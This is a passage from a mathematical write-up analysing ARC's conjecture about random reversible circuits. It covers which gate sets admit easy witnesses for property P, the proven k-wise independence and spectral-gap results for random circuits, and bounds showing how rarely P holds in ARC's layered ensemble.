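ARC's ensemble has neither problem. Each random gate is equally likely to send its three input bits to any of the eight three-bit strings, and every wire enters a gate in every layer. Any given input therefore becomes a uniformly random string of $3n$ bits after one layer and remains uniformly random after later layers. An input ending in $n$ zeros that is chosen in advance has probability exactly $2^{-n}$ of being a witness. With $n = 50$, a verifier that tests a million such inputs finds a witness for at most about one circuit in a billion. This calculation needs no assumption about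 mixing, but it covers only inputs chosen without looking at the circuit, and an algorithm that reads the gates might work out where to search.

### Gates that reduce P to linear equations

Circuits of two-bit gates show how a verifier can do this. They can include NOT gates, so they need not have any fixed strings, but they are still too simple.

Every reversible gate on two bits is affine, meaning that each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly negated. There are $4! = 24$ such gates. CNOT gates produce six of them, and combining each of the six with any of four patterns of NOT gates gives all 24. Chaining affine maps gives another affine map, so every circuit built from two-bit gates is also affine. Gay and colleagues give this as their reason for using gates on three wires.

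For an affine circuit, P becomes a question about linear equations. Write the input as $2n$ free bits $u$ followed by $n$ zeros. The last $n$ bits of the output are then

$$Mu \oplus c,$$

where $M$ is a table of 0s and 1s with $n$ rows and $2n$ columns, and $c$ is a string of $n$ bits. $V$ finds $c$ by running the circuit on all zeros. It finds each column of $M$ by running the circuit with one free bit set to 1 and comparing the result with $c$, which makes $2n+1$ runs in all. A witness is a solution of $Mu = c$. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of removing one unknown at a time, either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

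$V$ can therefore decide P exactly for every circuit in such an ensemble. To satisfy completeness for all other reversible circuits, it accepts any circuit that contains a non-affine gate. Those circuits never occur in the ensemble, so accepting them doesn't affect soundness.

P is also much less surprising here. With $n$ equations and $2n$ unknowns there are usually $2^n$ solutions, as many witnesses as we expect from a random permutation. But P holds whenever some combination of the equations cancels every unknown and leaves the contradiction $0 = 1$. For a uniformly random affine permutation, the probability of this is about $2^{-(n+1)}$. With $n = 10$ that is 1 in 2,048, compared with $10^{-445}$ for a random permutation.

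Adding a few non-affine gates to the ensemble isn't enough. Take a circuit of NOT and CNOT gates with $t$ Toffoli gates among them. $V$ can switch off the first Toffoli gate by requiring one of its controls to be 0. The circuit is affine up to that point, so this requirement is one more linear equation in $u$. The circuit is then affine up to the second Toffoli gate, which $V$ can switch off in the same way. Switching off all of them gives $n + t$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. If the equations look random, they nearly always have a solution as long as $t$ is at least six or seven below $n$, and any solution is a witness. A typical circuit therefore needs more non-affine gates than this, preferably many more. ARC's ensemble has plenty, since only 1,344 of the 40,320 three-bit gates are affine. A circuit with 1,000 gates has around 967 non-affine ones.

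### Gates that keep the number of ones

The Fredkin gate swaps its second and third bits when the first is 1. It isn't affine, and with helper bits it can compute anything an ordinary circuit can. But swapping bits doesn't change how many of them are 1, so the output of a Fredkin circuit always has as many ones as the input.

A circuit that keeps the number of ones must send the all-zeros string to itself, because it is the only string with no ones, so the easy-witness argument applies again. It applies even if we exclude that string from P. There are $2n$ inputs with a single 1 in the first $2n$ places, and the circuit sends them to $2n$ different strings with a single 1. Only $n$ strings with a single 1 have it in the last $n$ places, so at least $n$ of the outputs end in $n$ zeros. $V$ can find these witnesses by trying all $2n$ inputs.

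Fredkin circuits have further invariants that are harder to notice. On $m$ wires, a Fredkin gate swaps $\binom{m-3}{w-2}$ pairs of strings with $w$ ones, whichever wires it acts on. So the parity of the number of gates determines, for every $w$, the parity of the circuit's permutation of the strings with $w$ ones. Most weight-preserving permutations (those that keep the number of ones) don't fit this pattern. *Reversible Logic Synthesis with Minimal Usage of Ancilla Bits* (2015) uses parities of this kind to prove that Fredkin gates can't generate all weight-preserving maps, even with unlimited "borrowed" bits, which are spare wires whose starting values the circuit can't rely on. A single helper bit with a known value removes the restriction.

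### A classification of the possible invariants

A general theorem covers every gate set, so we don't need to test gates one by one. In *The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations*, Aaronson, Grier and Schaeffer worked out every class of transformations that a set of reversible gates can generate. They report Emil Jeřábek's result that each class is completely determined by its invariants, so a list of classes is also a list of what circuits can preserve. The table gives the main cases and what each implies for P, but leaves out some combinations.

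| What every circuit preserves | Example of a gate | Consequence for P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Toffoli, if helper bits are available | None from this source |
| The number of ones | Fredkin | Easy witnesses, so the conjecture is trivial |
| The remainder when the number of ones is divided by $k$ | For $k = 3$, the gate that swaps 000 and 111 | Little, if $k$ is small |
| Affine form | CNOT | $V$ can decide P with linear equations |
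| Whether two strings share an even or odd number of ones | The four-bit gate that negates all its bits if an odd number of them are 1 | The same, since all such gates are linear |
| Everything except the order of the bits and which ones are negated | NOT | $V$ can read the answer off the circuit |

The invariant in the third row is real but hardly changes the estimate for P. Suppose every circuit preserves the number of ones modulo 3. An input can then reach only about a third of all strings, but also only about a third of the strings that end in $n$ zeros, so the chance of landing on one of those is still about $2^{-n}$. This stops being true as the modulus $k$ grows, and once $k$ exceeds the number of wires, preserving the remainder is the same as preserving the number of ones.

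The first row needs more care because the classification assumes that circuits can swap wires freely and use any number of helper bits with known starting values, as long as they restore those values at the end. Aaronson and colleagues have good reason to allow helper bits, since without them a gate set could fail to generate a transformation only because it had nowhere to put intermediate results. But allowing them also hides the fault that evalu found. Aaronson and colleagues mention that an earlier classification, by Strazdins, had separate classes for functions that always map all zeros or all ones to themselves, and that theirs does not. Their classification counts a Toffoli gate as universal, meaning that it can generate every reversible transformation, but in the conjecture it is one of the worst gates to use alone.

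Many universal gates leave 000 unchanged. Aaronson and colleagues count 37,980 of the 40,320 three-bit gates, or 94%, as universal on their own. Of the 40,320, $7! = 5{,}040$ leave 000 unchanged. Among these, 168 are affine and another 120 preserve whether the number of ones is even or odd, so the remaining 4,752 are universal. If we built an ensemble from copies of a single universal gate picked at random, there would be about a 1 in 8 chance that every circuit returned all zeros when given all zeros.

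A fixed string is a problem only if it ends in $n$ zeros, which makes it a witness. Some gates fix only strings that don't. For example, a gate that flips its third bit when the first two are both 0 is a Toffoli gate with 0 and 1 swapped, so circuits made from it fix every string with at most one 0. For $n \ge 2$, none of these strings ends in $n$ zeros, so none is a witness. The two ensembles are identical up to relabelling, but the all-zeros test works only on the Toffoli circuits. If ARC had defined P in terms of strings ending in ones, the matching all-ones test would work only on circuits made from the swapped gate.

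### Parity and untouched wires

Even ARC's ensemble has an invariant. Every circuit of three-bit gates on four or more wires computes an even permutation. Each gate leaves at least one wire untouched, so it acts the same way on strings with a 0 on that wire as on the corresponding strings with a 1. Every swap therefore occurs twice, which makes the gate's permutation even, and composing even permutations gives another even one. These circuits therefore can't compute odd permutations, which make up half of all permutations.

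The chance of P is nevertheless exactly the same for a random even permutation as for a random permutation. Swapping the outputs of two fixed inputs that don't end in $n$ zeros turns every even permutation into an odd one and vice versa. The swap doesn't affect P, which depends only on inputs that do end in $n$ zeros, so half of the permutations with P are even. An observer who knew a circuit's outputs on all but two of the $2^{3n}$ inputs couldn't tell whether it came from the even permutations or from all of them, because one of the two ways to assign the remaining outputs is always even. He and O'Donnell say the distinction never plays an important role in their work.

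Wires that no gate touches, by contrast, can make the conjecture false. In ARC's example, the first $n$ bits are left alone and the rest are scrambled. Whether an input is a witness then depends only on its middle $n$ bits, so witnesses come in blocks of $2^n$, with one witness for each value of the untouched bits. The average number of witnesses is still $2^n$, but about $1/e$ of the circuits, or 37%, have none, so P holds for them by luck. In an ensemble of such circuits, P would be too common for any verifier to exist, and the average number of witnesses wouldn't reveal the problem.

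The chance of P depends on which wires are untouched and how many. If the last $n$ wires are untouched, every input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros, so P never holds. If $j$ of the first $2n$ wires are untouched and a random permutation acts on the rest, the chance of P is about $e^{-2^{n-j}}$. This is 0.03% for $j = n-3$ and 1.8% for $j = n-2$, and 1.8% is already too high for any verifier.

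A wire that keeps its value can also affect other wires. Suppose the gates never change the first $n$ wires but do use them as controls. Each setting of those wires then determines a permutation of the other $2n$. If these $2^n$ permutations behave like independent random ones, each has no witness with probability $1/e$, and P requires that none of them has one. The probability of that is $(1/e)^{2^n} = e^{-2^n}$, the same as the original estimate. Every circuit preserves its first $n$ bits in both cases, but the estimates differ because here those bits influence the rest.

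In ARC's ensemble, every wire enters a gate in every layer. If gates are instead placed one at a time, each on three random wires, some wires may not enter any gate. With $n = 10$, ten gates leave out about 10 of the 30 wires on average, while 100 gates almost never leave any out.

### Checking a proposed gate set

These checks can rule out an ensemble before anyone tries to prove that it mixes, but passing them doesn't guarantee that it does. He and O'Donnell note that almost all even permutations of $n$-bit strings need circuits of roughly $2^n$ gates, so circuits of reasonable size can compute only a tiny fraction of them, whichever gates are chosen. Whether the permutations they do compute look random depends on the wiring and the depth as well as the gates.

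1. Apply every gate, in every position, to the all-zeros string and to strings with one or two 1s. If no gate changes a string that ends in $n$ zeros, that string is a witness for every circuit. If only some gates change it, estimate how many circuits contain none of them.
2. Check that the set includes gates that aren't affine, and that a typical circuit has many more than $n$ of them.
3. For each gate and each input, write down the change in the number of ones. If it is always zero, reject the set. If all the changes are multiples of some $k$, compare $k$ with the number of wires. Aaronson and colleagues have published a program that finds a gate's class from its table of outputs, but it assumes helper bits, so it doesn't replace the first check.
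4. Check that every wire can influence the last $n$ output bits, or that the exceptions are too few to matter.
5. For any invariant that remains, imagine a random permutation that respects it. Work out the chance that a particular input is a witness, which should be about $2^{-n}$ for every input that one can name in advance. Then work out the chance that there are no witnesses. This has to be below 1% for a verifier to be possible at all, and close to $e^{-2^n}$ for P to be the coincidence that ARC had in mind.

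## Choosing the wiring and depth so that the circuit mixes

Even with a good gate set, a circuit's outputs won't resemble those of a random permutation if it has too few gates or if some of its wires never interact. ARC would like its circuits to be pseudorandom, but nobody has proved that random reversible circuits of polynomial size are. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, trace the conjecture that they are to Gowers and call it wide open. A proof would imply that there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), and therefore that P ≠ NP.

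Mathematicians have proved weaker results, which concern only $k$ inputs at a time. The number of wires is $m$, which equals $3n$ in ARC's circuits.

### Looking random on k inputs

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. Two distributions with no outcome in common are at distance 1.

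A random permutation $g$ of the $m$-bit strings is *ε-approximately k-wise independent* if, for every choice of $k$ distinct inputs, the list of outputs

$$(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_k))$$

is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of a uniformly random list of $k$ distinct strings. Someone who picks $k$ inputs in advance and sees only their outputs can then tell $g$ from a truly random permutation with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. Because the definition covers every choice of inputs, a single string that no circuit changes violates it already at $k = 1$.

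$k$-wise independence for small $k$ doesn't guarantee much. A uniformly random affine permutation is exactly 3-wise independent, with $\varepsilon = 0$, but it is far from 4-wise independent. Four inputs that differ only in their last two bits, which are 00, 01, 10 and 11, XOR to all zeros. An affine map always sends them to four outputs that also XOR to all zeros, while a random permutation does so with probability only about $2^{-m}$. Solving linear equations is also enough to decide property P for every circuit in this affine ensemble.

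### Following k strings through a circuit

To prove approximate $k$-wise independence, we can follow $k$ inputs through the same circuit and write the current strings as a table with $k$ rows and $m$ columns. Each gate changes at most three columns and applies the same permutation to every row. The gates are independent, so the tables form a Markov chain, in which the next table depends only on the current one and the new gate. If the final table is close to uniformly distributed over all tables with distinct rows, whichever of these tables the chain starts from, the circuit is approximately $k$-wise independent.

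We can work this out by hand for four wires. Suppose each gate is a uniformly random three-bit permutation and acts on three wires chosen at random. With $k = 1$, a gate replaces three bits with fresh random ones and leaves the fourth unchanged. One of the original bits survives $t$ gates only if every gate skips the same wire, which has probability $4 \cdot 4^{-t}$. The distance from uniform is exactly $\tfrac34 \cdot 4^{-t}$, or 19% after one gate, 4.7% after two and 1.2% after three.

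With $k = 2$, take two strings that differ on a single wire. The next gate skips that wire with probability 1/4. The strings then agree on all three of the gate's wires, and they go on agreeing there afterwards. Otherwise the gate sends two different three-bit strings to a random pair of different ones. These can differ in seven ways, three of which involve only one wire. The strings therefore still differ on exactly one wire with probability

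$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac37 = \tfrac47,$$

or 57%. For a random permutation the figure is 4/15, or 27%. The same calculation gives 41% after two gates and 33% after three. The excess over 27% is about 30 percentage points, then 14, then 6.5, and in the long run each gate multiplies it by 13/28, or 0.46.

This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the difference between the two is the *spectral gap*. The gap is 15/28 for pairs and 3/4 for single strings. *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* (Brodsky and Hoory, 2008) points out that adding rows never increases the gap, because the longer table contains the shorter one.

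A gap gives a bound on the number of gates. Each gate shrinks the deviation from uniform by a factor of at least $1 - \text{gap}$, but the chain starts in one of roughly $2^{mk}$ states, as far from uniform as it can be. Making up for that takes about

$$\frac{1}{\text{gap}}\left(mk + \log\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

gates, up to a constant. If gates come one at a time on three random wires, the gap is at most $3/m$, because a given wire escapes each gate with probability $1 - 3/m$. So this method can never give a bound much better than $m^2k$ gates.

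### How the bounds improved

Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle later inspired ARC, proved the first result in *An Almost m-wise Independent Random Permutation of the Cube* (1996). He showed that composing three-bit gates on random wires makes the images of any $k$ points nearly uniform. For fixed $k$, his bound on the number of gates grows like $m^8$. His proof uses canonical paths, a technique that picks a route between every two states of the chain and shows that no single step lies on too many routes. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff used the same technique to reduce the bound to about $m^3k^3$ gates.

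Brodsky and Hoory instead compared the circuit with a well-understood chain that replaces one row of the table at a time with a new random string. That chain has a gap of order $1/k$. About $m$ gates can carry out one of its steps, and by randomizing how they do so, Brodsky and Hoory showed that the circuit's gap is smaller by a factor of at most order $m^2$. The circuit's gap is therefore at least of order $1/(m^2k)$, which gives a bound of order $m^3k^2$ on the number of gates needed to reach an error of $2^{-mk}$.

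He and O'Donnell used methods from the study of random quantum circuits to raise the gap to about $1/(mk)$. They also handled *brickwork* circuits, whose wiring is much more rigid because gates act only on neighbouring wires, in a fixed pattern. Some layers have gates on wires 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and so on, and others shift this pattern by one wire. A whole brickwork layer has a gap of about $1/k$, so the circuit needs about $mk^2$ layers. Almost all the randomness is in the choice of gates, and the wiring needs hardly any.

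Two papers from 2024 then improved the bound for gates on random wires in different ways. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) replaces the gap with another measure of the chain's speed, its log-Sobolev constant. This constant is harder to estimate, but using it reduces the term for starting from a single state from $mk$ to roughly $\log(mk)$. However, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ now multiplies the bound instead of being added to $mk$, so the method is best when the error doesn't have to be tiny.

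*Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (Chen, Haah and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the gap that does not depend on $k$. The proof starts from a set of permutations, found by Martin Kassabov, that mixes quickly however many strings one follows. It builds each permutation from about $m$ three-bit gates, then shows that random gates mix nearly as quickly. The gap is at least of order $1/m^3$ for every $k$. For $k$ up to about $2^{m/6.1}$, it is $1/m$ up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the largest possible.

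The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its last column, which applies each formula to 300 wires with $k = 4$ and an error of 1%, is useful only for comparing the formulas. "XOR gates" are the DES[2] gates, which XOR a random function of two wires into a third.

| Work | Gates and wiring | Size needed | Gates in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | Three-bit gates, random wires | $m^3k(m^2+k)(m^3+k)$ gates | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
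| Hoory and co-authors | XOR gates, random wires | $m^3k^3$ gates | 1.7 billion |
| Brodsky and Hoory | XOR gates, random wires | $m^2k(mk + \log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | 430 million |
| Gay and colleagues | XOR gates, random wires | $mk(mk + \log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | 1.4 million |
| Gay and colleagues | XOR gates, brickwork on a line | $k(mk + \log\frac1\varepsilon)$ layers | 480,000 |
| Gay and colleagues | XOR gates, fixed pattern on a square grid | $\sqrt m\,k^3$ layers, for error $2^{-\sqrt m k}$ | 110,000 |
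| Gretta and colleagues | XOR gates, random wires | $mk\log\frac1\varepsilon$ gates, for $k \le 2^{m/50}$ | 8,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | All three-bit gates, random wires | $m(mk + \log\frac1\varepsilon)$ gates | 360,000 |

The better of the last two bounds depends on the error. At an error of 1%, the log-Sobolev bound is smaller by a factor of 45. At an error of $2^{-mk}$, the log-Sobolev bound becomes $m^2k^2$, so the $m^2k$ bound of Chen and colleagues is better for large $k$.

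Since then the main advance has been on the quantum side. In *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap*, Baer and Haah (2026) proved that two brickwork layers of random quantum gates have a gap above $2^{-53}$. This bound is tiny, but it holds for any number of qubits and any value of the quantum counterpart of $k$. No comparable result seems to exist for reversible circuits of ordinary bits. Chen and colleagues expected their techniques to give a gap of about $1/m$ for a reversible brickwork layer, which would be larger than $1/k$ only when $k$ exceeds $m$. In September 2026, *Optimal Scaling of Unitary Design Formation in $U(1)$-Symmetric Random Circuits* still relied on the earlier papers for $k$-wise independent permutations made of local gates.

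### Why a random gate is almost like fresh random bits

The brickwork proof of Gay and colleagues relies on a comparison with a process that is trivial to analyse. In every row of the table, this process replaces the bits on a set $S$ of wires with new independent random bits, then does the same for another set $T$. If $S$ and $T$ together cover all the wires, the resulting table is completely random.

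A circuit can't do this, because it has to apply the same permutation to every row. But suppose the $k$ rows look different from one another on $S$. A uniformly random permutation of the strings on $S$ then sends them to $k$ random strings that are all different. Independent random bits would give $k$ random strings that might occasionally coincide. The total variation distance between the two is just the chance of a coincidence, which is at most

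$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2 \cdot 2^{|S|}}.$$

With four rows and 20 wires in $S$, this is about 1 in 175,000. The comparison is between drawing with and without replacement, which differ little when the pool is large.

The comparison fails when two rows coincide on $S$, because a permutation of $S$ keeps them equal there however often one applies it, whereas fresh bits would separate them. Such tables are rare, and the chain soon leaves them. The two rows differ somewhere outside $S$, so a random permutation on a set that overlaps both $S$ and the region where they differ is likely to make them differ on $S$ too. Gay and colleagues separately bound the probability that the chain leaves these tables and add this bound to the main estimate.

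So far the permutations act on large blocks of wires, while each of the circuit's gates acts on only three. A lemma that the physicist Bruno Nachtergaele developed for chains of particles that interact only with their neighbours connects the two cases. It derives a gap for a long line from a gap for a short one, provided that random permutations on overlapping blocks combine almost like one random permutation on their union. The comparison with fresh bits shows that they do when the blocks have at least about $\log k$ wires, so that $k$ different strings fit easily. For shorter blocks, Gay and colleagues use the older bound of Brodsky and Hoory.

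In two dimensions, the blocks are the rows and columns of a square grid of wires. The circuit applies an independent one-dimensional random circuit to each row, then to each column, and repeats this about $k \log k$ times. *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) introduced these circuits as the first natural class of random reversible circuits whose depth grows more slowly than $m$. A gap alone cannot prove such a result, because the gap is at most 1 and so the formula always gives at least $mk$ steps.

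Gay and colleagues therefore estimate the total variation distance directly, sorting the lists of grids by how many of their rows coincide. If two grids differ in only one row, scrambling the rows leaves all the other rows identical, but the next round of column scrambling spreads the difference across the grid. If no rows coincide, a single round of row scrambling already brings the list close to random. This early randomization reduces the factor in the estimate due to starting from one state from $2^{mk}$ to about $2^{\sqrt m k}$, and the required depth falls accordingly.

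### How shallow a circuit can be

The wiring alone also sets a minimum depth. If the circuit is so shallow that wire 1 can't influence the last wire, then two inputs that differ only on wire 1 always give outputs that agree on the last wire. Under a random permutation, the outputs would agree there slightly less than half the time. The total variation distance is therefore at least 1/2, so the circuit fails at $k = 2$. People call this a light-cone argument, by analogy with the limit that the speed of light puts on influence.

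On a line, a three-bit gate carries an influence at most two wires further, so 900 wires need at least 450 layers. On a $30 \times 30$ grid, an influence must travel 29 places along and 29 down, which takes at least 29 layers. These lower bounds grow like $m$ and $\sqrt m$, the same rates as in the theorems of Gay and colleagues, so for fixed $k$ the depths in those theorems are optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

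Random wiring is much less restrictive. One wire can influence at most three wires after one layer and nine after two, so seven layers could be enough for it to reach all 900. Reaching every wire is necessary but not sufficient, since affine circuits can connect every input to every output and still fail at $k = 4$.

### A good gap in an ensemble with a fixed input

A spectral gap computed numerically to test a new ensemble can be badly misleading, because the result depends on how the gap is defined. The usual definition is the distance from the first eigenvalue, 1, to the second, even when the two are equal. Gay and colleagues instead measure the distance from 1 to the largest eigenvalue *below* 1. Their chain includes tables with repeated rows, and since no circuit can separate two equal strings, the chain splits into disconnected parts. Each part has its own eigenvalue of 1, and they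 want to know how quickly the chain mixes within each part.

But the gap doesn't tell us how many parts the chain has. For example, suppose each step of an ensemble leaves the all-zeros string in place and applies a uniformly random permutation to the other $2^m - 1$ strings. At $k = 1$ the chain has two parts, the all-zeros string and everything else. The eigenvalue 1 appears twice and all the others are 0, so the gap as Gay and colleagues define it is 1, the largest possible. Yet on the all-zeros input, the total variation distance from uniform is $1 - 2^{-m}$ after any number of steps, which is about 94% for four wires.

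Circuits made only of Toffoli gates, which never change the all-zeros string, have the same fault. This doesn't affect the theorems, because the XOR gates can take any list of $k$ distinct strings to any other for $k$ up to $2^m - 2$. Brodsky and Hoory, and Chen and colleagues, define the gap so that it is zero if the gates can't take every such list to every other, which makes their definition safer for an untested gate set. Alternatively, one can count how many times the eigenvalue 1 occurs among tables with distinct rows. It occurs once if the ensemble mixes.

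### Four-wise independence does not give pseudorandomness

Hoory and his co-authors conjectured in 2004 that a composition of random local permutations is pseudorandom if it is 4-wise independent up to an exponentially small error. "Local" means that each output bit of a step depends on only a fixed number of input bits, and "pseudorandom" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the composition from a random permutation. Four is a sensible threshold for two reasons. A random affine permutation is 3-wise independent but easy to tell from a random permutation, so three is not enough. Also, any set of permutations that can take any four distinct strings to any four distinct strings will, after enough compositions, produce at least all the even permutations.

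The conjecture would have been very useful to ARC. He and O'Donnell noted that, together with their theorem at $k = 4$, it would imply that brickwork circuits are pseudorandom at a depth only slightly more than proportional to the number of wires. The conjecture ARC cites in support of its estimate for P uses the same depth, which probably comes from this argument.

The conjecture is false. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) constructs a random local permutation whose repeated composition is 4-wise independent but not pseudorandom, and extends the result to $k$-wise independence for any fixed $k$. The counterexample was built for this purpose, so it is little evidence that ordinary random circuits fail. But it means ARC can't infer pseudorandomness just from a theorem that the circuit is $k$-wise independent for some small $k$.

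The quantum version of the counterexample, by Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, looks more like an ordinary ensemble. Nearly every step applies a random Clifford gate. Clifford gates are a family of quantum gates with so much algebraic structure that efficient algorithms can recognise the states they produce. About one step in $m^2$ applies a non-Clifford rotation. After roughly $m^2\log^2 m$ steps, the circuit passes every test that uses a fixed number of queries, but it fails an efficient test that uses about $\log^2 m$ queries. The construction resembles affine circuits with only a few Toffoli gates, where the rare gates are also too few to destroy the structure left by the common ones.

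$k$ also can't be raised far enough to rule out every efficient algorithm. Such an algorithm may make any polynomial number of queries, so $k$ would have to grow faster than every polynomial, and there are too few polynomial-size circuits for that. To be close to $k$-wise independent, an ensemble needs about as many circuits as there are lists of $k$ outputs, or $2^{mk}$. With $n = 10$, ARC's ensemble has $m = 30$ wires and about $10^{6{,}414}$ circuits, or roughly $2^{21{,}307}$, so $k$ can't exceed $21{,}307/30 \approx 710$.

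### What the theorems give for ARC's circuits

An ARC circuit has $n^3$ gates on $m = 3n$ wires. Suppose first that the gates came one at a time, each on three random wires. This is the ensemble of Chen and colleagues, who draw each gate from the same distribution as ARC. Their bound of $m^2k = 9n^2k$ gates for approximate $k$-wise independence would then allow $k$ of about $n/9$, with an error as small as $2^{-mk}$. The bound of Gretta and colleagues, which is for XOR gates, would allow $k$ of about $n^2/20$ at an error of 1%. The counting limit on $k$ grows like $n^2\log n$, so for large $n$, $n^2/20$ is nearly as much independence as $n^3$ gates can provide.

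These are growth rates, not guarantees for any particular circuit. With $n = 100$, they give $k = 11$ and $k = 500$. The first estimate omits logarithmic factors large enough to cancel the 11, and the second theorem applies only up to $k = 2^{300/50} = 64$.

But none of these theorems, as stated, covers ARC's circuits, which have $n^2$ layers of gates that each use every wire. The brickwork results require each gate to act on fixed neighbouring wires, and the results for random wires place one gate at a time instead of a full layer.

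Part of the theorem of Chen and colleagues does carry over. Averaging over all the permutations a gate could be is a projection, which keeps some components of a distribution and deletes the rest. The gates in a layer act on separate wires and don't interfere, so the layer deletes every component that any one of its gates would delete. Taken alone, each gate in an ARC layer acts on three random wires, just like a gate of Chen and colleagues. A layer's spectral gap is therefore at least as large as that of one such gate.

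This argument is valid but loose, because it counts a layer of $n$ gates as one gate. ARC's $n^2$ layers therefore count as only $n^2$ gates, while the theorem requires about $9n^2k$, so the argument guarantees nothing at that depth, even for $k = 1$. This is far too pessimistic, since any single input becomes exactly uniform after one layer.

Pairs of inputs also mix well. If two strings differ on one wire, only one gate in the next layer receives different bits, and its outputs differ on 12/7 wires on average. With 30 wires, a rough calculation using averages suggests that the strings differ on about half the wires after ten layers. The chance that they differ on exactly one wire is still at least $(3/7)^{10}$, or 0.02%, which is thousands of times the chance under a random permutation. After all 100 layers, $(3/7)^{100}$ is about $10^{-37}$, which is negligible.

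In the brickwork theorem, packing the gates into layers increases the gap by a factor of about $m$. Something similar very likely holds for ARC's random layers, though none of these papers proves it. Either of two small changes would give an ensemble that a proven theorem covers. One is to keep ARC's layers but use $n^3$ of them instead of $n^2$, which brings $k$ back to about $n/9$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The other is to keep the $n^3$ gates but place them one at a time, since that many gates almost never leave a wire untouched.

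## How rare the property provably is in a random circuit

ARC's figure of $e^{-2^n}$ for the chance of property P is correct for a uniformly random permutation, but no ensemble of polynomial-size circuits produces one. In a random circuit with about $n^3$ gates, the exponent grows as $n^2$ instead of $2^n$. For $n = 20$, the chance is at least about $10^{-428}$, far larger than the $10^{-455,391}$ that ARC's figure gives.

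### An upper bound from pairs of inputs

Let $X$ be the number of witnesses, so that P holds exactly when $X = 0$. For a uniformly random permutation, $X$ has mean $2^n$ and a variance slightly below $2^n$. Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity lands at least $d$ away from its mean with a chance of at most its variance divided by $d^2$. A circuit without witnesses is $2^n$ below the mean, so

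$$\Pr[X = 0] \le \frac{2^n}{(2^n)^2} = 2^{-n}.$$

This bound is much weaker than $e^{-2^n}$, but it needs much less. The mean and variance of $X$ depend only on how the circuit treats one or two inputs at a time, so approximate pairwise independence is enough. With total variation error $\varepsilon$, each of the $2^{4n}$ ordered pairs of inputs can shift the average of $(X - 2^n)^2$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $2^{2n}$ gives

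$$\Pr[X = 0] \le 2^{-n} + 2^{2n}\varepsilon.$$

For brickwork circuits on a line, Gay and colleagues reach an error of $2^{-mk}$ with $k$ inputs and $m$ wires. For pairs of inputs on $3n$ wires, the error is $2^{-6n}$, which adds only $2^{-4n}$ to the bound on the probability of P. With $n = 10$, that probability is at most 0.1%, and the error adds about $10^{-12}$ to the bound.

An error of 1% would be useless here, because the extra term would then exceed 10,000. Even a sharper inequality than Chebyshev's couldn't prove a bound below 1% from that error alone. Consider an ensemble that gives the circuit of $3n$ NOT gates 1% of the time and a uniformly random permutation otherwise. Its error is at most 1% for any number of inputs, yet P holds in at least 1% of draws.

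An argument that uses only pairs of inputs also can't give a bound much better than $2^{-n}$. Uniformly random affine permutations are exactly 3-wise independent, and they have P with probability about $2^{-(n+1)}$, only a factor of two below the bound.

### The same bound for ARC's layers

None of the mixing theorems covers ARC's ensemble, but pairs of inputs are simple enough to work out directly. When a random gate receives two different three-bit strings, it outputs a uniformly random pair of different strings. So for two different inputs $x$ and $y$, the output on $x$ is uniformly random regardless of where the two outputs differ. Both inputs are witnesses if the output on $x$ ends in $n$ zeros, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$, and the two outputs agree on the last $n$ wires.

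To find the chance that they agree there, we go through the circuit backwards, keeping a set $S$ of wires on which the two strings have to agree. At the output, $S$ is the last $n$ wires. When a gate has one wire in $S$, identical inputs give outputs that agree on that wire, and different inputs give outputs that agree there with chance 3/7. We get the same probabilities if we drop the wire from $S$ with chance 3/7 and otherwise require the strings to agree on all three wires entering the gate. When a gate has two wires in $S$, we drop both with chance 1/7 and otherwise require agreement on all three. When all three wires are in $S$, they stay in $S$.

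Eventually $S$ is either empty or contains every wire. If it is empty, the outputs agree on the last $n$ wires. If it contains every wire, they agree only if $x = y$. Each step preserves the average of $2^{-|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of wires in $S$. With one wire in a gate, for example,

$$\tfrac12 = \tfrac37 \cdot 1 + \tfrac47 \cdot \tfrac18.$$

The average starts at $2^{-n}$, and an empty $S$ contributes 1 to it, so $S$ ends up empty with a chance of at most $2^{-n}$. If $u$ is the chance that $S$ is still neither empty nor full after all $n^2$ layers, the same calculation as before gives

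$$\Pr[X = 0] \le 2^{-n} + 2^n u.$$

After the first few layers, $u$ roughly halves with each layer. At $n = 10$ there are 100 layers, so the second term is negligible.

In ARC's ensemble, then, P holds with probability below 1% for all $n \geq 7$. A probability this low is necessary for a verifier to exist. ARC's Neyman had guessed that P holds for an exponentially small fraction of circuits. He thought combinatorics could plausibly prove this, starting from the random assignment of wires to gates in the first layer, but said he hadn't worked through the mathematics. His guess was right, and the proof does rely on the random wiring, but it uses the wiring in every layer, not just the first.

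### More inputs at a time

Chebyshev's inequality averages a polynomial of degree 2 in $X$. If the circuit handles $k$ inputs at a time almost randomly, for some even $k$, we can average polynomials up to degree $k$. Take any polynomial $q$ of degree $k/2$ with $q(0) = 1$. Its square is never negative and equals 1 whenever P holds, so the average of $q(X)^2$ is an upper bound on the chance of P. For a random permutation, $X$ very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. With the best choice of $q$, the bound is approximately

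$$\Pr[X = 0] \lesssim \left(1 + \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{2!} + \dots + \frac{\mu^{k/2}}{(k/2)!}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = 2^n.$$

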